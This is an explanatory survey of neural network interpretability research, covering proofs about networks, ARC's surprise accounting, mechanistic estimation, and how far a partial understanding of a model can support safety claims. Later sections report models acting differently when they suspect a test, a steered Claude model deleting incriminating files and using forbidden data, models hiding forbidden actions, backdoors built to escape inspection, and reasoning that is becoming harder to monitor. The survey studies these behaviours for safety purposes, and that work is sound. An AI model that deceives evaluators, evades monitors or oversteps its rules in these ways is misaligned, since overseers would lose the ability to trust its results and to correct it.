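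Yip and colleagues found that the MLP does something like estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. The sum is close to the true area, which has a simple formula, so they could use the formula in place of the MLP if they could bound the error.

Yip and colleagues measured an actual error of 3% to 5% of the typical area, depending on which of the network's four main curves they tested. Their proof guaranteed only that the error was below a limit of 48% to 70%, which is 11 to 16 times the actual error. To compute this limit quickly, they assumed that each curve was as steep everywhere as at its steepest point and that the errors never cancelled out. In reality, the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and neighbouring errors partly cancel. They did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The guarantee also applies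 only to the MLP's output, not to how often the network gets the right answer.

### Attempts on language models

Each of these proofs took researchers a lot of manual work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers. Its main experiments are on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories.

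The proof would go through the model layer by layer and limit the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's description of them:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

Here K is the most that the layer could magnify any difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. A real layer may magnify most errors much less, but the proof has to allow for the worst case.

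Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The method uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total on average. Penalising the overlap in training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. The trade-off was similar in other models across a thousandfold range of sizes. The method can give a meaningful limit within one MLP layer, but the limit for the whole model is still too loose to guarantee anything.

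In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with larger models, including GPT-2, but set out to prove only how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder could be from the part of the model it describes when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. A verifier calculated an upper limit on this difference for a range of activations around the sentence, and a search for bad cases gave a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the verifier's caution alone does not explain the growing difference.

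Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 cut the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because the model itself is fragile, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

Their proofs cover one layer at a time. To join them into a proof about the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the range already checked for the next. At layer 6, the ranges they used were about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, for example that the same tokens continue to receive the most attention, but only for inputs close to one original input. Neither method gives a guarantee covering every possible input,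 like the one Gross and colleagues had for their tiny network.

### Whether the method can scale

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach will work for larger models. They see loose guarantees as a sign that researchers don't yet understand the network well enough, and expect the guarantees to improve as interpretability does. On this view, a compact proof is useful even when its guarantee is loose, because it shows where an explanation is incomplete.

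The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. These interactions usually have no pattern, but it is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone expects it.

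The results so far fit ARC's view better. The guarantees were fairly tight for a network with one attention head, much looser for a single MLP, and useless for a whole language model with only 33 million weights. Writing proofs automatically would save researchers time, but it wouldn't explain why the errors cancel. Proofs also need an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but which nobody has for giving a harmless answer.

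Still, a proof that fails for a whole model may succeed for one layer or one narrow behaviour, and ARC's objection is weaker there because there are fewer interactions to bound. Both groups also think giving up certainty may help. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens, and ARC is developing such estimates, which it calls heuristic explanations. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC's estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, but it could turn out to be wrong if someone finds a pattern that ARC missed.

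## Counting the length of an explanation in bits

ARC's *heuristic explanations* give a best guess about a network without the guarantee of a proof. ARC judges such an explanation by how many bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

A heuristic explanation treats everything about a network as random except the structure somebody has pointed out. People already reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros. According to ARC, interpretability researchers do too. In one image network, an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, and the weights between them suggest that the early neuron helps activate the later one. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, but researchers assume there is none until someone finds one.

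The conclusion is therefore open to revision, and it can be badly wrong before it is revised. If someone has planted a backdoor in a network, a heuristic explanation that misses it will still give a confident estimate. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, and expects to build the explanation while the network trains, so that it can account for how any backdoor got there.

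### Surprise accounting

The surprise of an event, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is its probability. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. ARC scores an explanation with this formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things that had to be true of the network for the explanation to apply. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

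ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate joins them. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and some wires have a NOT, which swaps true and false. The circuit looks random, but its output is always true.

There are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 fair coins all landing heads, or 256 bits.

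The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so 256 TRUEs in a row are less surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The 1 is the cost of noticing that the gate is an OR when it could have been an AND.

There is also a pattern in the NOTs. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT, so the partners always carry opposite values. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. If two partner gates are of different kinds, their outputs remain opposite, but if they are of the same kind, the relationship disappears. Nobody has yet looked at which kinds they are, so the best guess is that each layer of gates halves the correlation, from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the final OR. That raises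 the chance of a TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Checking the 15 pairs costs 15 more bits:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. By De Morgan's law, "A and B" is the opposite of "not A or not B", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE. Noticing this takes 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates, after which nothing about the output is surprising.

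| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of ANDs with ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. A search that kept only steps with a clear benefit would have discarded the pattern and missed the 23-bit explanation, which depends on it.

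The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but that is specific to this example. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random by design, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

In practice, researchers wouldn't know beforehand that a large network always behaves in a certain way. They could run the circuit on a sample of inputs and conclude that it outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for that weaker claim, and it would show that the output is TRUE every time. So an explanation of what a network usually does might also reveal what it does in cases too rare to appear in a sample.

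### When a lookup table is the best explanation

Jacob Hilton of ARC designed the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its exact opposite. This settled 23 choices that would otherwise have been free: the final gate, 15 pairs of wires and seven pairs of gates. An explanation of 23 bits accounts for all of them, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one. ARC uses the same test for trained networks, counting a network's performance as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

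By this test, someone can fully understand a network without having a short explanation of it. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,024 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the answers have no pattern. A lookup table takes 1 bit per answer, or 1,024 bits, which is no better than having no explanation. But training had to get each answer right separately, and no shorter explanation exists. ARC accepts the lookup table as good enough here.

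If a 10-bit rule gave the right answer to 1,000 of the 1,024 questions, the explanation could consist of the rule and a list of the 24 exceptions. Picking out one question among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the total would be 10 + 24 × 10 = 250 bits. A lookup table would be a poor explanation in this case, because it would leave out the rule. Lillicrap and Kording expected large networks to be full of arbitrary facts, such as the colour of the balloons in a song. If they are right, even the best explanation of such a network will be mostly a lookup table.

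### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The researchers have spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether one number times a first coefficient exceeds the other times a second coefficient. The coefficients differ across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048.

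| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights and the sizes of four | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The remaining mismatch predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, so almost no surprise is left. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, and they consider the network fully understood. Checking regions one by one would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

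The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 weights, and believe they more or less understand it. They have not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. The same idea let them design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design, so the trained network may do the task differently.

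### The choice of reference class

In ARC's example, noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit only because Hilton assumed that every gate is either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. A reader objected that this *reference class*, the set of circuits that might have occurred instead, is arbitrary. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, noticing an OR would take 4 bits.

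The choice can even change which of two explanations is shorter. Suppose circuits in the reference class have a NOT on only one wire in ten. Two partner wires will then differ only 18% of the time, so finding eight pairs that differ is more surprising than before. The pattern of NOTs now takes about 21.8 bits, which raises the total for the explanation that includes it from 107.17 to about 114 bits. The explanation that mentions only the last gate stays at 107.25 bits, so it is now the shorter of the two. The full explanation is still much shorter than either, at about 30 bits.

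Hilton conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, called it one obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting, and said the core issue remained unresolved. The objection seems less serious when one explanation is far shorter than its rivals, as in this circuit. It is more serious for ARC's test of full understanding, where the exact number of bits matters.

### Describing activations or weights in as few bits as possible

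*Minimum description length*, an older principle based on a similar idea, selects the model of some data that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the model and any extra information needed to recover the data from it. If the data were the Boolean circuit's 256 answers, the principle would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the behaviour briefly but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves that way. Researchers who apply the principle to a network therefore have to decide which part of its internal state to describe.

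Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to activations. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary of features. The message has to name each active feature and give its strength, which takes roughly

active features × (log₂ of the dictionary's size + bits per strength)

With 100 active features, a dictionary of 1 million features and 8 bits per strength, this comes to 100 × (20 + 8) = 2,800 bits per token. Naming a feature in a dictionary of 33.6 million takes 25 bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter message only if it describes the activations equally well with fewer than 85 active features. The usual training penalty, on the total strength of the active features, does not count the longer names, so it tends to favour enormous dictionaries of very narrow features.

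Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The dictionaries with the shortest descriptions had features for substantial line segments. Features for whole memorised digits, or for tiny fragments of digits, gave longer descriptions. This is encouraging because most people would also divide a digit into pen strokes.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the principle to weights. Their method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training penalises using many components on any one input and using complicated components, and these penalties stand in for a count of bits. They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these networks represented five features in two dimensions, and the method recovered a separate component for each feature.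 The method was hard to scale to larger networks. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), was less sensitive to its settings and worked on slightly larger networks.

A short description of activations can reflect patterns in the data as much as anything the network does, and it leaves out how one layer's activations produce the next. Components of the weights are parts of the mechanism, so they come closer to explaining the computation. But these two studies of weights covered only small models, while researchers can already train feature dictionaries for very large ones.

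### Whether a short explanation always exists

All of these methods assume that a short explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center turned this into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025).

The conjecture is about *reversible* circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Such a circuit C turns a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

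- For every circuit C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π that V accepts.

(Polynomial here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambled its inputs at random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

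(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and this fact could serve as the explanation.

Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, much like ARC's Boolean example. That version was too easy, because V could test a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without needing an explanation. Sampling doesn't help with property P when n is large, because the inputs that violate P are too rare to find that way.

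If the 99% were 100%, V would never make a mistake, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a counterexample to a statement can be checked quickly, the absence of counterexamples also has a short, quickly checkable proof, which most computer scientists doubt. The 1% lets V accept some circuits that lack property P, which it probably has to do. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the others with no pattern. It has roughly a 37% chance of having P by luck. Since V has to accept every circuit that has P, it will probably also have to accept the circuits of this kind that don't.

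Nobody has published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

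Logic circuits are only a stand-in for neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for networks that could replace them. They found that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function that turns negative sums into zero (ReLU) meets this condition only if one subtracts a constant from it. For such networks, the coincidence would be that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that people should then expect AI models to contain some.

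Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation of polynomial length exists and that a computer can check it quickly. Finding that explanation could still take an impractical amount of computation, and it could be far too long for a person to read.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. The center expects an algorithm, rather than people, to read the explanation and estimate something useful, such as how often the network does something catastrophic.

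The usual way to estimate the probability of an event is to run the network on random inputs and count how often the event happens, but this takes too many runs when the event is very rare. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply them.

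In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" estimation method that, given an explanation no larger than roughly the size of the network, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a particular question, the method has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network did, so training and explaining it would together take at most about twice as long as training alone.

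"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains it as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs. A sampler would estimate that its average output is 1. If the network's known structure suggested an average of 0, a mechanistic method would count only the 100 inputs it had checked and leave its estimate for all the others at 0. This caution is meant to guard against a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

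ARC's main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a multi-layer perceptron without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the weights change it. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*, which include each neuron's average, how much it varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

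For a network 256 neurons wide, tracking cumulants of one order higher takes about 256 times as much computation and reduces the squared error by a factor of about 256. Sampling 256 times as many inputs does the same, so the basic method is about as efficient as sampling. Wu and colleagues improved the method by storing the higher-order cumulants more compactly. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a strict enough limit on the error, the compact version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

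| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, at width 256 |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage is greatest for rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method was off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

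These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. Deep networks also remain difficult. ARC started a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). A blog post by jamesrahenry reports that methods based on formulas lost the first phase, on networks with 32 layers. One team calculated that the standard formula method would have come only about fifth even if every approximation were replaced by the exact value. This is a single informal account, but it fits the trend in Wu and colleagues' results.

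In December 2026, ARC reported a theoretical setback. It had conjectured that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling, by a small but growing margin. This would have been useful because the margin, unlike the term "mechanistic", has an exact definition, so AI systems could have searched for methods that achieved it. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents methods with this advantage for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfies a random logical formula. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which the researchers verified by computer. They say the counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle and is only a small reason to doubt it. They also concluded that it had been a mistake to spend about a person-year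 on a formal problem that AI would soon have a good chance of solving.

The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. Wu and colleagues' method works because random weights keep each layer's activations close to a bell curve. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method would need some advice about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. It has no mechanistic estimate of the accuracy of the trained network with 432 weights that matches sampling, and says it would consider one a major breakthrough.

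## Which questions can be answered without a complete account

How much of a network researchers have to explain depends on the question. They have answered useful questions about language models with billions of weights, although ARC does not fully understand a network with 432. One clear example is enough to show that a network represents a concept, but to show that it has no harmful goal, researchers have to rule one out everywhere, including in the parts that nobody can explain.

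### Whether a network represents a concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the idea that a text is fictional. They only need to find one feature that responds to fictional text and affects what the model writes. The feature might turn out to track something that often accompanies fiction, such as dialogue, but the researcher can check this with more tests of the same feature, without interpreting the rest of the network.

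Showing that a model doesn't represent fiction takes far more work than showing that it does. If a researcher searches one layer and finds nothing, the model may still represent fiction in another layer, or in a form that the tool can't detect.

A fuller description of a network's activations may not help researchers detect a concept they have already chosen. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes were better at detecting a concept chosen in advance. The team had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but Nanda and colleagues report that this was mostly wrong.

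### What caused one output

In a companion post on its new priorities, the team at Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that writes a security hole into software that monitors other AI systems. The model may have been scheming, or it may have misunderstood the task. The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that researchers gather evidence about one action and don't try to prove that the model is safe in general.

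Researchers can often identify a cause of a model's behavior without a complete account of its internals, by changing a suspected cause and running the model again. For example, if a model writes unsafe code when given an ambiguous instruction but safe code once someone clarifies it, the ambiguity was a cause of the unsafe code, whatever else was happening inside the model.

The same approach works on a model's written reasoning. Researchers can test whether one sentence mattered, without examining any activations, by rerunning the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer 40 times in the first set and 75 times in the second, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

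A positive result is again more informative than a negative one. A component with a backup can matter even if disabling it seems to have no effect. Finding one cause also doesn't rule out others. The ambiguous instruction and a wish to sabotage the software could both have contributed to the security hole. Showing that a model wasn't scheming is therefore harder than showing that it was, even for a single action.

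### How often a behaviour occurs

A question about frequency needs an estimate with a known error. If a model does nothing harmful in 100 test runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

To bring this limit down to one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million clean runs. Even then, a model that handles 10 million conversations a day could misbehave ten times a day.

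This calculation requires no understanding of the network's internal state, although estimates based on a network's structure might eventually need less computation than sampling. It does require that the test runs be a fair sample of what the model will face in use, and that the model behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Safety tests often fail the first condition because researchers deliberately write unusual scenarios to elicit misbehaviour. They fail the second if the model detects the test and behaves better as a result.

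### Whether a harmful goal is absent

The claim that a network has no harmful goal applies to the whole network. Any unexplained part weakens the claim, and how much depends on how likely it is that a harmful goal would be in that part.

Suppose researchers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal. They examine every part of the model they can explain, using a method that would certainly recognise such a goal in those parts, and find none.

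| Chance that a harmful goal, if there is one, is in the unexplained part | Chance that the model has one after a clean examination |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

If the researchers have explained 95% of the network and a goal is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the first row applies and the examination is very reassuring. But a goal that influences the model only in rare circumstances would leave few traces in the data researchers use to build their explanations, so it might well be in the 5% they haven't explained. Explaining 95% of the network could then leave them about as worried as before.

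The table also assumes a perfect method. In practice, a harmful goal could depend on many components that each look harmless, and someone could read a correct description of each one without noticing the goal. Cryptographers have also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviours in some kinds of network so that no efficient inspection can find them.

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The claim about failure is right for the last row of the table but too pessimistic for the first, and nobody knows which row describes a real model. The companion post from Google DeepMind is slightly more encouraging, since it counts a failed attempt to make a model misbehave as a good sign.

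### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had a practical reason to look inside a model without a full account of it. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, they tested it on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that gave it an opportunity to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% its output mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

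According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, its good test results might not carry over to real use, because models that say they are being tested rarely do anything harmful. The researchers could have discarded every run in which the model mentioned a test, but that would have helped only if it always said when it suspected one.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features that had strengthened most on the safety tests were for fake or fictional content. On the honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the features could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

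Then they tried to suppress the suspicion by *steering*, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations or subtracting one while the model runs. They chose 14 patterns, of which ten were features from the autoencoder and four came from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt as a list of numbers and subtracted the second list from the first. If the lists were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1). To push the model towards treating a scenario as real, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from its activations at every token.

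Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests much less often. Some of them also made it misbehave.

| Test | Runs that mentioned a test, before steering | Harmful actions before steering | Highest rate after steering | Rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
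| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that suppressing the original features had a specific effect.

In one honeypot test, the model worked for a company that had been passing trade secrets to students, and it had a chance to delete the incriminating files before an inspection. Normally it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers used steering to suppress an internal pattern that represents being tested, the model finished its routine work and deleted the files. Its original refusal may have depended partly on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. However, it deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether to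 do so, and models that misbehave without steering usually write some. The steering may simply have made it think less carefully.

The researchers also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with the model. When steered, the model again behaved worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. In one conversation, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

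Nanda and colleagues say that steering revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%", which makes the finding sound firmer than it was. The figure was the highest from 14 patterns on one set of prompts, and most of the patterns gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Even ignoring that, eight harmful actions in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. The figure also comes from a model with altered activations, in scenarios designed to tempt it, so it doesn't show how often the ordinary model would misbehave in use.

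### What the steering left unexplained

The experiment gave good evidence that the model represented something related to tests and that this affected some of its behaviour, but it didn't show how. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. A pattern may instead have combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", so that subtracting it removed some of both. Anthropic thinks this less likely because the pairs of prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

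The features also explained only a small part of the model's normal behaviour. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model 1,000 times without steering and looked at the runs in which it didn't mention a test. In those runs, the strength of the four main features was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would misbehave.

The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to fool them, and no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training. But the published lists contain only the ten features that increased most on each set of prompts, at one layer, from a dictionary with feature numbers above one million. Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight" and accepts that finding no evidence of deception does not rule it out.

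When Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often but misbehaved hardly more than before. Hua, a researcher who had run similar experiments on other models, suggests that Opus 4.5's training had made its behavior depend less on the thought of being tested. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling the honeypots.

The same result could also mean that the steering failed to remove suspicions the model didn't voice. Hua would have been more confident if Anthropic had steered several layers and reduced the mentions of tests to zero. A commenter objected that this might only make the model less willing to talk about tests, without removing its suspicion. Researchers can't easily tell which has happened without knowing how the model recognises a test.

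The question is still open for later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found had suspicions it did not voice. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

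### Why two teams changed their priorities

Nanda and colleagues argued that the Sonnet case showed researchers could do important safety work with a "highly incomplete understanding" of a model. By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up full reverse engineering as its main aim, disappointed by the progress so far, including its own. Feature dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and backup components made experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and actions, while most interpretability methods explain one step at a time.

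The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that should indicate whether a method will help with future ones. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. This is a much better test than measuring how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations, because success would show that a method can find a goal. If the method finds nothing, the model may still have a hidden goal. To conclude that it has none, researchers would need to know how often the method misses planted goals and whether goals that arise by accident are harder to find.

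Nanda and colleagues still regard full reverse engineering as one worthwhile bet among several. Nanda was harsher in the talk, saying that work aimed at near-complete understanding had been useless in the Sonnet case, where subtracting the difference between two prompts worked instead. That seems unfair to sparse autoencoders, which helped reveal that the model's representations of fake content had strengthened during training. One of their features was also one of the two patterns that caused several kinds of bad behaviour in the automated audits.

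Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in December 2026. Lindsey and Nanda had both contributed to the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues almost two years earlier, but Lindsey gives more urgent reasons for the change. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to know why. These questions concern the causes of particular outputs, so researchers can make progress on them with a partial account.

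The team also wants to monitor models for harmful intentions that they don't express. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations can be useful without explaining the whole model, but anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it misses a harmful intention.

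### The case for a full account

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer, still defends the ambitious aim. In its 2025 essay, it argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can measure every part of a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like. It estimated that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full time, so slow progress might be due more to the field's small size than to the difficulty of the problem. Goodfire acknowledges that success is not guaranteed.

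The newer evidence concerns single neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata helped start found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed from a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff between one job and two, and on whether weak activations are counted.

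Research by Anthropic Fellows supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

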